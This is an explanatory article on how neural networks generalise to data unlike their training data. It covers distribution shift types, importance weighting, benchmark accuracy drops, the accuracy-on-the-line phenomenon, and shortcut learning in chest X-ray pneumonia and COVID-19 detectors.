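# Out-of-distribution generalisation in neural networks: how models behave on inputs unlike their training data

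## What does it mean for an input to be out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a trained model's ability to handle inputs that come from a different source than its training data. In machine learning, developers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. The programs discussed here are mostly neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable values, called parameters. They turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. A network can be very accurate on inputs that resemble its training examples and much less accurate on others. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. The make of the machine, its calibration and the scanning protocol all affect the picture, so a system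 trained on pictures from other scanners can fail on the new ones, even though the patients are the same.

### Training, testing and the i.i.d. assumption

Suppose a hospital wants to use a patient's cholesterol level to predict whether that patient will develop heart disease. It gathers past records, each pairing an input $x$ (the cholesterol level) with a label $y$ (healthy or diseased). A model $f$ turns $x$ into a prediction $f(x)$, and a loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Training searches for the parameter values that minimise the average loss over the training records, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In practice, developers use a smoother loss because the 0-or-1 loss has no slope to guide the search.

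A low training loss is weak evidence that a model will do well on new data, because a flexible enough model can fit every training record, including accidental details, and still do badly on the next patient. This failure is called overfitting. Developers therefore set some records aside before training and measure the model's error on this held-out test set. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) call this the de facto way to estimate how a model will do on new data.

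The estimate relies on the assumption that all the records, in both the training and test sets, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same probability distribution. Under that assumption, the law of large numbers applies, and the average loss on a growing test set converges on the expected loss on future draws. For the estimate to hold for future patients, they must also be draws from that distribution. A good test score is no evidence that they are, because randomly splitting one set of records makes the training and test sets alike whether or not future patients resemble them.

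### Risk under two distributions

Call the distribution behind the training data $P$ and the distribution that the model meets in use $Q$. The risk of a model is its expected loss, and there is one risk for each distribution:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Ordinary training can do well when $P = Q$. If $P$ and $Q$ differ, there is a distribution shift, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as an out-of-distribution (OOD) problem.

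The two risks can differ greatly even when the model's parameters stay the same. Suppose a model errs on 2% of common cases and 40% of rare ones. If 95% of cases are common and 5% are rare, its error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. If the same model is used where the two kinds are equally frequent, its error rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%. A reported error rate is therefore incomplete without the distribution it applies to. Yu and colleagues mention that accuracy can easily drop in this way when demographic groups that are a minority in the training data dominate the test data.

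The rare cases in the second place are not a new kind of input, since $P$ could have produced any of them. Strictly, then, "out of distribution" describes the process that inputs come from, and a single input may fit both distributions equally well. Mohseni and colleagues reserve "out-of-distribution sample" for an outlier that shares no meaningful content with the training data, but in broader usage the term covers any input from $Q$ when $Q$ differs from $P$.

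If the difference between $P$ and $Q$ is known, data from $P$ can sometimes give the risk under $Q$. The trick is to multiply and divide by the same quantity. With $p$ and $q$ for the probabilities under $P$ and $Q$,

$$R_Q(f)=\sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

where $w = q/p$ is the importance weight (for continuous quantities an integral replaces the sum). In words: average the losses on data from $P$, but count each record more heavily if it is more frequent under $Q$. In the example a common case gets the weight 0.5/0.95, about 0.53, and a rare case 0.5/0.05 = 10. A test set of 1,000 records from the original mix would hold about 950 common cases with 19 errors and 50 rare ones with 20 errors. The weighted total is 0.53 × 19 + 10 × 20 ≈ 210 errors per 1,000, or 21%, and nobody had to collect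 a record from $Q$.

The estimate is noisy because about 200 of the 210 weighted errors come from just 50 records. Three more errors among those records would change the estimate by three percentage points. The noise can be much worse than this. Kouw and Loog work out the weights when $P$ is a bell curve with variance 1 and $Q$ is a wider one with the same centre. Once the variance of $Q$ passes 2, the variance of the weights is infinite. One record is then likely to receive an enormous weight and the others almost none. The method is still in regular use. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes it as widely adopted, credits it to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, and studies how to make it work when the weights have no upper limit.

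### Where the weights run out

Reweighting works only within the support of $P$, which is the set of inputs (here, input-label pairs) to which $P$ gives non-zero probability. Outside it, the weight's denominator $p$ is zero and there are no records to reweight. Suppose that 10% of the cases under $Q$ are of a third kind, absent from $P$, and that the common and rare kinds make up 45% each. Reweighting gives the common and rare kinds' contribution to the error rate, 0.45 × 2% + 0.45 × 40% = 18.9%. The true error rate could be anything from 18.9% to 28.9%, depending on how the model does on the third kind, about which the data from $P$ provide no information.

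Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove the general version in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. If the support of $P$ covers that of $Q$, the weighted risk equals the true risk for every model. If some of $Q$ lies outside the support of $P$ and the loss is always positive, the weighted risk is too low for every model. Cross-entropy, a popular loss for classifiers, is always positive. In their toy task, a model must separate red points from blue ones across a two-by-two grid of squares, but its training data come only from the two left-hand squares. Under one arrangement of the colours, weighted training produced a boundary that also worked on the right-hand squares. Under another, it failed completely. A model may well be right where $P$ has no support, but we cannot establish that using data from $P$.

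*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an even smaller example. Inputs are points in a square, and the correct label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower. All the training points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, so the correct rule, "upper half means 1", and a wrong rule, "left half means 1", both fit the data perfectly. In the other two quarters, the wrong rule mislabels every point. Unlabelled points from those quarters would not help to choose between the rules. Labelled points from there would help, and Fang and colleagues add a few such records to the training data. An assumption about how the missing quarters relate to the training quarters would also help. Theorists have derived upper bounds on error under shift, but these need assumptions of the same sort.

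### Kinds of shift

One way to classify shifts is by which part of the distribution changes. A joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ and $p(x,y) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and each of the standard types of shift changes one factor and keeps the other factor in the same product fixed.

In covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes while the relation between inputs and labels, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Kouw and Loog imagine a survey, conducted in a city's main square, on whether the city is overpopulated. People from the crowded centre are over-represented and tend to answer yes, while people from the outskirts, who would say no, are under-represented. Under covariate shift, the weight reduces to $q(x)/p(x)$, which can be estimated using inputs from $Q$ without their labels.

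Label shift, or prior shift, is a change in the label frequencies, $p(y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Mohseni and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays gathered in summer, when the disease is uncommon, that doctors then use in winter. Weighting each training example by the ratio of its class's frequency in deployment to its frequency in training is enough to correct for this kind of shift.

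Concept shift changes $p(y\mid x)$, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, if a hospital widens its definition of "complication", a patient record once labelled "remission" may now be labelled "complication". Reweighting old records cannot correct for this without labelled data from $Q$.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) classifies distribution shifts in another way. It separates the features that determine a label from those that merely accompany it, such as an aeroplane's colour or whether it is flying or parked. Problems arise when the accompanying features shift, which can happen in two ways. In a diversity shift, some features occur under only one of the two distributions. In a correlation shift, the features occur under both, but their link to the label changes. A spam filter can face either. If 30% of a firm's mail starts to arrive in a language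 that the training mail never contained, that is diversity shift. If the filter has learned that messages sent at night are nearly always spam, and the firm then takes on clients overseas, the time of sending becomes a less reliable sign of spam, which is correlation shift. The correct label for any given message has not changed, which distinguishes this from concept shift.

Ye and colleagues measure the two with

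$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz,$$

where $z$ stands for the accompanying features, $S$ is the region in which $p$ or $q$ is zero and $T$ the region in which neither is. Both measures run from 0 to 1. For the new language, $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ is half of 0.3, or 0.15. For the clue about the hour, suppose that half of all mail arrives at night before and after, and that the share of spam goes from 90% to 50% at night and from 10% to 50% by day. Then $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ is 0.4. When they estimated both quantities for existing image benchmarks, most turned out to contain nearly all of one and little of the other, so a method that does well on one benchmark may have met only half the problem.

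Inputs that an attacker has crafted to cause a mistake are a separate question. Mohseni and colleagues classify the resulting mistakes as adversarial error, distinct from distributional error.

### Why "outside the training data" is hard to define

When we fit a curve to points on a graph, interpolating between the known points is fairly safe, but extrapolating beyond the last one is not. The usual way to extend this distinction to many dimensions is to use the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every training point. In two dimensions, its outline is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A prediction counts as interpolation if the new point is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

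Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this picture is no guide for the data neural networks work on. Each added dimension gives a new point another way to fall outside the convex hull of the earlier ones. They cite a 1988 theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball of $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of $N$ earlier ones goes to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ falls short of it. The theorem describes the limit of large $d$, but as a rough guide, the threshold at $d = 100$ is about 11 trillion points, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

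In simulations, Balestriero and colleagues found that the chance of a new point falling inside the hull of the training data depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data. Real images lie on a thin, curved surface within the space of possible pixel values, but that surface's lower dimension doesn't by itself make new images more likely to fall inside the hull. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, yet no point on it lies inside the polygon formed by other points on it. Using a network's internal description of an image instead of the pixels doesn't help much either. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers that a trained image network computes for each picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept a random few. With 10 of the numbers, 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20, 26% did,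 and with 30, only 1% did.

These test images were ordinary held-out data, so they were in distribution even though they lay outside the hull. Lying outside the hull therefore does not by itself make an input out of distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already observed, citing Hastie and colleagues (2009), that data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even in the i.i.d. case.

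Networks extrapolate all the time in the hull sense, but this describes their success on fresh draws from $P$ and has no bearing on how they perform under a different $Q$. The hull test also ignores distance, so a point just past the edge counts the same as one far away. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that all test images fall outside the hull, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". Balestriero and colleagues themselves ask for a better geometrical definition, one that would track how well models generalise.

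Inputs inside the hull can also be out of distribution. The pixel-by-pixel average of a cat photograph and a lorry photograph lies inside the hull of any dataset that contains both, though no camera would produce it. *Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) builds its OOD tests inside the hull by cutting connected regions out of the interior of 40 tabular datasets. In that paper, whether such a gap counts as a shift depends on its size relative to the pattern the model has to learn. If the correct answer rises and falls like a wave across the data, a gap much shorter than the wavelength is harmless, but a gap about as long as the wavelength contains variation the model has had no chance to see.

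Support is the better criterion, but it is hard to apply. A bell curve gives some density to every number, so strictly, no number is outside its support. Johansson and colleagues therefore require the density of $P$ to be at least some minimum $\epsilon$ wherever $Q$ has support. The smaller $\epsilon$ is, the noisier any weighted estimate. They also note that overlap becomes less likely as the number of dimensions grows. Another difficulty is that the support of $P$ has to be inferred from a sample. Fang and colleagues concede that existing statistical tests can detect that two samples come from different distributions but are poor at detecting whether the supports differ.

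Developers of models trained on text and images from the web usually do not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot list what was in it. Someone who writes a test question that seems new therefore cannot rule out contamination, the presence of that question or a similar one in the training data.

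## How much accuracy do models lose on new data, and can the loss be predicted?

Researchers measure how much accuracy a model loses under distribution shift by testing it on data from the training distribution and on data from a different one. The losses they have found range from about 3 to about 60 percentage points. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because hundreds of them use the same few public datasets and anyone can compare them.

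### Rebuilding two old test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) kept the shift as small as they could by following the original methods to build new test sets for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes and much smaller pictures. They took the new CIFAR-10 pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original, and the new ImageNet pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, choosing uploads from about the same period as the old ones. People then removed pictures that did not show the intended class. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team did this in place of the paid students who had checked the original. For ImageNet, the team hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, as the original researchers had. The new test sets are CIFAR-10.1, with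 about 2,000 pictures, and ImageNetV2, with 10,000.

Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a standard ResNet fell from 93.5% to 85.2%. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) reported drops of 4 to 10 points in an earlier version of the CIFAR-10 experiment.

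The obvious suspect was overfitting to the test set. Researchers had reused the same test pictures for almost ten years and kept whatever scored well on them, so the scores might have reflected those particular pictures. Write $\hat R_S$ for a model's measured error on the old test set $S$ and $\hat R_{S'}$ for its error on the new one, with $P$ and $Q$ the distributions behind them. The rise in error then splits into three parts:

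$$\hat R_{S'}-\hat R_S=(\hat R_{S'}-R_Q)+(R_Q-R_P)+(R_P-\hat R_S).$$

The first part of the loss is random variation in which new pictures were drawn, about one point either way for 10,000 pictures. The second is the effect of the shift, and the third is overfitting to the old test set. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, although they should have lost more if overfitting were the main cause, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the old test set. Each extra point of accuracy on that set went with about 1.7 extra points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.1 on ImageNetV2, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could have added the same amount to every model's loss, which would not show up in this comparison, but they still consider the shift the more likely cause.

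Small differences in how test pictures are chosen can lower models' accuracy. At least ten workers judged each candidate picture for ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. ImageNetV2 had an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the 0.71 of the original test pictures, but accuracy on it was 11.8 percentage points lower on average. Accuracy was only 3.2 points lower on a second test set from the same pool, which had an average selection frequency of 0.85, and 2.1 points higher on a third, which had an average of 0.93. All three sets contained only correctly labelled pictures.

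The match between 0.73 and 0.71 was misleading. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that some Flickr pictures had high selection frequencies only because the few workers who saw them happened to approve. A fair coin can likewise land heads ten times in a row, but its next ten flips will average about five heads. When 40 workers judged each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could account for all but 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop they started from. Most of the ImageNet drop therefore came from pictures that were also harder for people to recognise. The correction does not cover CIFAR-10, where a small test by Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old.

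### Larger shifts

ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues designed purely for testing, is further from ImageNet. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), it shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and these contain 18,574 pictures of movable indoor objects. The objects vary more than ImageNet's in rotation, scale and how much of them is hidden. Leading classifiers' performance dropped by about 40–45% from its ImageNet level. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the original test for giving models whole cluttered scenes when their task was to name a single object. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, therefore ran the models on the isolated objects, which recovered only around 10–15% of the loss. Borji also found that many of the pictures were hard for people.

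*WILDS* (2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. One contains photographs from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, and the task is to identify the animal species, if any. Models are trained on photographs from more than 200 cameras and tested on photographs from others, with different backgrounds, lighting and angles. Performance is measured by macro F1. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its appearances that the model identifies with the share of the model's predictions of that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores, so rare species count as much as common ones. It was 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones. In another dataset, Camelyon17, the task is to detect whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and accuracy was 93.2% on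 slides from the training hospitals but 70.3% on slides from a new hospital, where guessing would have given 50%.

*WILDS* includes only datasets on which standard models lost a lot, so these gaps are not typical of all shifts. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026), a perspective article in *PLOS Biology*, cites a larger gap for a network trained on more than 3 million camera-trap images from 18 studies across the United States. The network scored about 97% within its training domain and as little as about 36% on other datasets from the same region.

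As with ImageNetV2, part of such a gap may come from the new data being harder for any model. *WILDS* gives the example of wheat fields where the plants grow closer together, which makes the heads harder to pick out even for a model trained on those fields. The loss caused by the shift itself can be measured by keeping the test data the same and changing the training data. In a satellite-image task, a model trained on pictures from before 2013 scored 32.3% on pictures from 2016 onwards, in the region where it did worst. When the training data also included some of the later pictures, the figure was 48.6%, so the first model had lost about 16 points to the shift.

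### Accuracy on the line

The classical theory of distribution shift gives bounds of the form $|\mathrm{acc}_P(f)-\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)|\le d(P,Q)$, where $d$ is a distance between the two distributions. Unless this distance is small, the bound allows almost any OOD accuracy, so two models with equal in-distribution accuracy could have very different OOD accuracies.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found much more order than this. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. Before plotting, they applied the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$ to both. $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, so the transform turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. It stretches the scale near 100%, where each further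 point is harder to gain. On this scale, the models fell close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q(f))\approx u\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P(f))+v.$$

The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, equals 1 when every point is on the line. It was 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1, 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite images. More training data from the same source, longer training or different settings almost always moved a model along the line.

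Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier a skill $s$, and that the chance of a right answer is $\Phi(s-\tau)$. This is the probability that a standard normal variable $\varepsilon$ is below $s-\tau$, or in other words that $\varepsilon+\tau$ is below $s$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\varepsilon+\tau$ follows one with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$. The classifier's accuracy is therefore

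$$\mathrm{acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

and the probit transform leaves a linear function of $s$. Two test sets give two linear functions of the same $s$, so each is a linear function of the other. A harder test set has a larger $\mu$, which lowers the line.

Suppose the slope $u$ is 1 and the intercept $v$ is −0.35. A classifier with 84% in-distribution accuracy then gets $\Phi(0.65)$, or 74%, on the new data, and one with 97.7% gets $\Phi(1.65)$, or 95%. The first loses ten points and the second fewer than three, although the shift is the same for both. The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that the same pictures are hard for all classifiers. Recht and colleagues do not claim that this is the correct explanation.

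### Effective robustness

Since more accurate models tend to lose less anyway, a small drop does not show that a model copes unusually well with the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed comparing each model with the trend. If $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model with in-distribution accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

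$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)).$$

Suppose a model has 75% accuracy in-distribution and the line predicts 60% on the new data. If the model scores 72% there, its effective robustness is 12 percentage points. If it scores 60%, its effective robustness is zero, even if 60% is high compared with other models of the time.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, 86 of which had some feature or training method meant to make them robust. On unaltered pictures, most of these methods gave no effective robustness. Among the accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and the best of them gained one or two percentage points. But one network trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line. Miller and colleagues later found that CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, was slightly above the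 line for a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set.

Training can also raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both in-distribution and new data. One test scored models on their worst prediction among nearly identical video frames. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks were an average of 6.7 points above the line on this test, but for one common architecture, the training lowered accuracy on the same frames by an average of 8.5 points. Effective robustness rose only because in-distribution accuracy fell so far that the line predicted an even larger drop on the frames.

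### Where the line breaks

On Camelyon17, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy do not follow a linear trend. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Averaging each network over ten training runs did not remove the spread. In-distribution scores would therefore give a hospital little help in choosing among these networks.

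The line also fits badly when the shift is random noise added evenly to the pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures. To explain this, Miller and colleagues analyse a case where the two classes are round, bell-shaped clouds of points in $d$ dimensions and the classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their width by $\gamma$, and moves their centres in a random direction. They prove that the transformed accuracies lie near a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$, with a deviation that shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses, so moving the clouds that way barely affects its accuracy.

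The proof fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Real pictures vary far more in some directions than in others, so adding noise that is equally strong in every direction makes their clouds rounder. To check this, the researchers gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the pictures, and $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The proof also fails if someone chooses the direction of the shift based on the models. ImageNet-A is an example, because its makers kept only pictures that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than that ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that point scores rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy.

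In some settings the line slopes downwards, so models that do better in-distribution do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the label, can cause this. A model can fit a wrongly labelled record only by using some detail that distinguishes the record from similar ones. If such details hardly matter under $P$, the model loses little accuracy in-distribution, but a shift that changes them will cause errors. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on OOD error for linear classifiers under such conditions. They add that spurious features can have the same effect by taking the place of the features that determine the label.

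Even where OOD accuracy follows in-distribution accuracy, a model that scores above the line on one new test set may be no more likely to do so on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, with up to 32 billion parameters. The task was natural language inference, deciding how one sentence relates logically to another. They trained each model further on a small sample from one of two datasets and tested it repeatedly during training, on that dataset and on seven others. For each of the seven, they fitted a curve that predicts the OOD score from the in-domain score at the same point in training. The difference between the actual and predicted OOD scores is essentially effective robustness, measured along a single training run. They then asked whether these differences rise and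 fall together on different test sets.

Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. Two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The raw scores varied just as much. The largest OPT model, trained on one dataset, scored 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, where guessing gives 50%. They tested only one task, with at most 128 training examples, and could not rule out contamination. But their result agrees with Taori and colleagues' earlier finding in images that robustness to artificial distortions poorly predicted robustness to natural shifts. One OOD test set is therefore weak evidence that a model "generalises".

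### Predicting accuracy without labels

Using the line to predict accuracy at a new hospital or forest requires knowing its slope and intercept. These differ from one shift to another, and finding them directly means testing several models on labelled data from the new place. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate them without those labels, by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow nearly the same one, so the slope and intercept for agreement can be used to predict accuracy. If agreement gives a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3 on probit-scaled axes, a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy should score about 80% on the new data. The method is of little help on a shift like Camelyon17, where accuracy doesn't follow a line.

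Other methods use a model's confidence in each answer. One method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it on in-distribution data equals the model's known accuracy on that data. If 90% of answers are above the threshold on in-distribution data and 70% are on new data, the predicted accuracy on the new data is 70%. This works only if the model is less confident where it makes more mistakes.

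*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The methods ranked accuracies well on artificially corrupted images, on which researchers had mostly tested them before, but generally failed on natural shifts. The ImageNet tests used 109 classifiers from a public software library, so they do not establish how well the methods would work on the large multimodal models of 2025 and 2026. For any model, though, a method that uses only the inputs cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged.

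O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that the only true evaluation for a particular use is a test on data from that use. They call most, if not all, current measures of transferability severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks, because scores can be unrelated or even inversely related to real error rates. In one of their examples, on bird flocks, the models with the best benchmark scores did not give the most accurate results when people checked them by hand. This criticism is fair for Camelyon17 but too strong for the satellite images, where in-distribution accuracy predicts the order of the models well, though not how many points they will lose. They recommend that papers link to online tools with which readers can run a model on their own labelled data. With 400 independently drawn records and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about four points either way, so a rough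 estimate does not take much data.

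## Why do networks learn cues that fail elsewhere?

Models lose some accuracy on new data because they rely on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not in general. Researchers call a decision rule built on such features a shortcut. A shortcut passes the usual held-out test because the features predict the label there too. Two studies found shortcuts in chest X-ray models and identified the features those models were using.

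### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

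The study used the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random picture with pneumonia than to a random picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new pictures from those hospitals and 0.815 on pictures from Indiana. But its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai pictures alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. The combined AUC was higher than either because it also compares pictures from different hospitals, and the hospital alone usually indicates which of those pictures shows pneumonia.

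Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The rates above roughly reproduce this. About 92% of the pneumonia X-rays in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, ranking by hospital therefore puts them in the right order about 73% of the time. Another 25% of pairs come from the same hospital and count as half right, so the total is about 0.86.

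Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to show left and right was a strong clue, but removing it would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

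This showed that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia detector used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
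|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the higher the model scored at the two training hospitals. In Indiana, every unbalanced model scored below the balanced one. The Indiana scores have a margin of error of about ±0.09, because only 39 pictures there showed pneumonia. Even so, the gap between the last two columns is too large to be due to chance.

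Training on a single hospital's data does not necessarily remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### COVID-19 detectors and the marks on an X-ray

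Early COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of this problem. Their developers often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, taken from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their second dataset came from a single region of Spain, but its positive and negative images still came from separate collections.

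DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two datasets and tested them on both. On new pictures from the dataset they were trained on, the networks had AUCs above 0.99. On the other dataset, the AUC was 0.76 for networks trained on one dataset and 0.70 for those trained on the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half to three-fifths of their advantage over guessing.

The gap could have had causes other than a shortcut. The networks might have been too complex, but simpler models had the same gap. The two datasets might also have defined a positive case differently, because the Spanish patients had been diagnosed by a laboratory test, whether or not the disease was visible on the X-ray. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only Spanish cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

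To find the cues, the researchers made saliency maps, which score each pixel by its effect on a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the left-right markers, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also changed the markers and the edges.

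They then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half for the negative X-ray. It fell from over 99.99% to about 99% for the positive one, so the model must have used other cues too. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

How people assemble a dataset affects which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study, reports that two other cues, sharpness and contrast, separated positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an open dataset put together by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

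### When the cue carries real information

The pneumonia result can be explained without a special theory of neural networks, because knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia in the training data. Suppose that a shadow on an X-ray is five times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. By Bayes' rule, the shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five. This raises the probability from 34.2% to 72% at Mount Sinai, but from 1.2% to only 6% at NIH. A model with the lowest possible average loss on these data must therefore give different probabilities for the same shadow at the two hospitals, so empirical risk minimisation (ERM) favours a model that uses the hospital.

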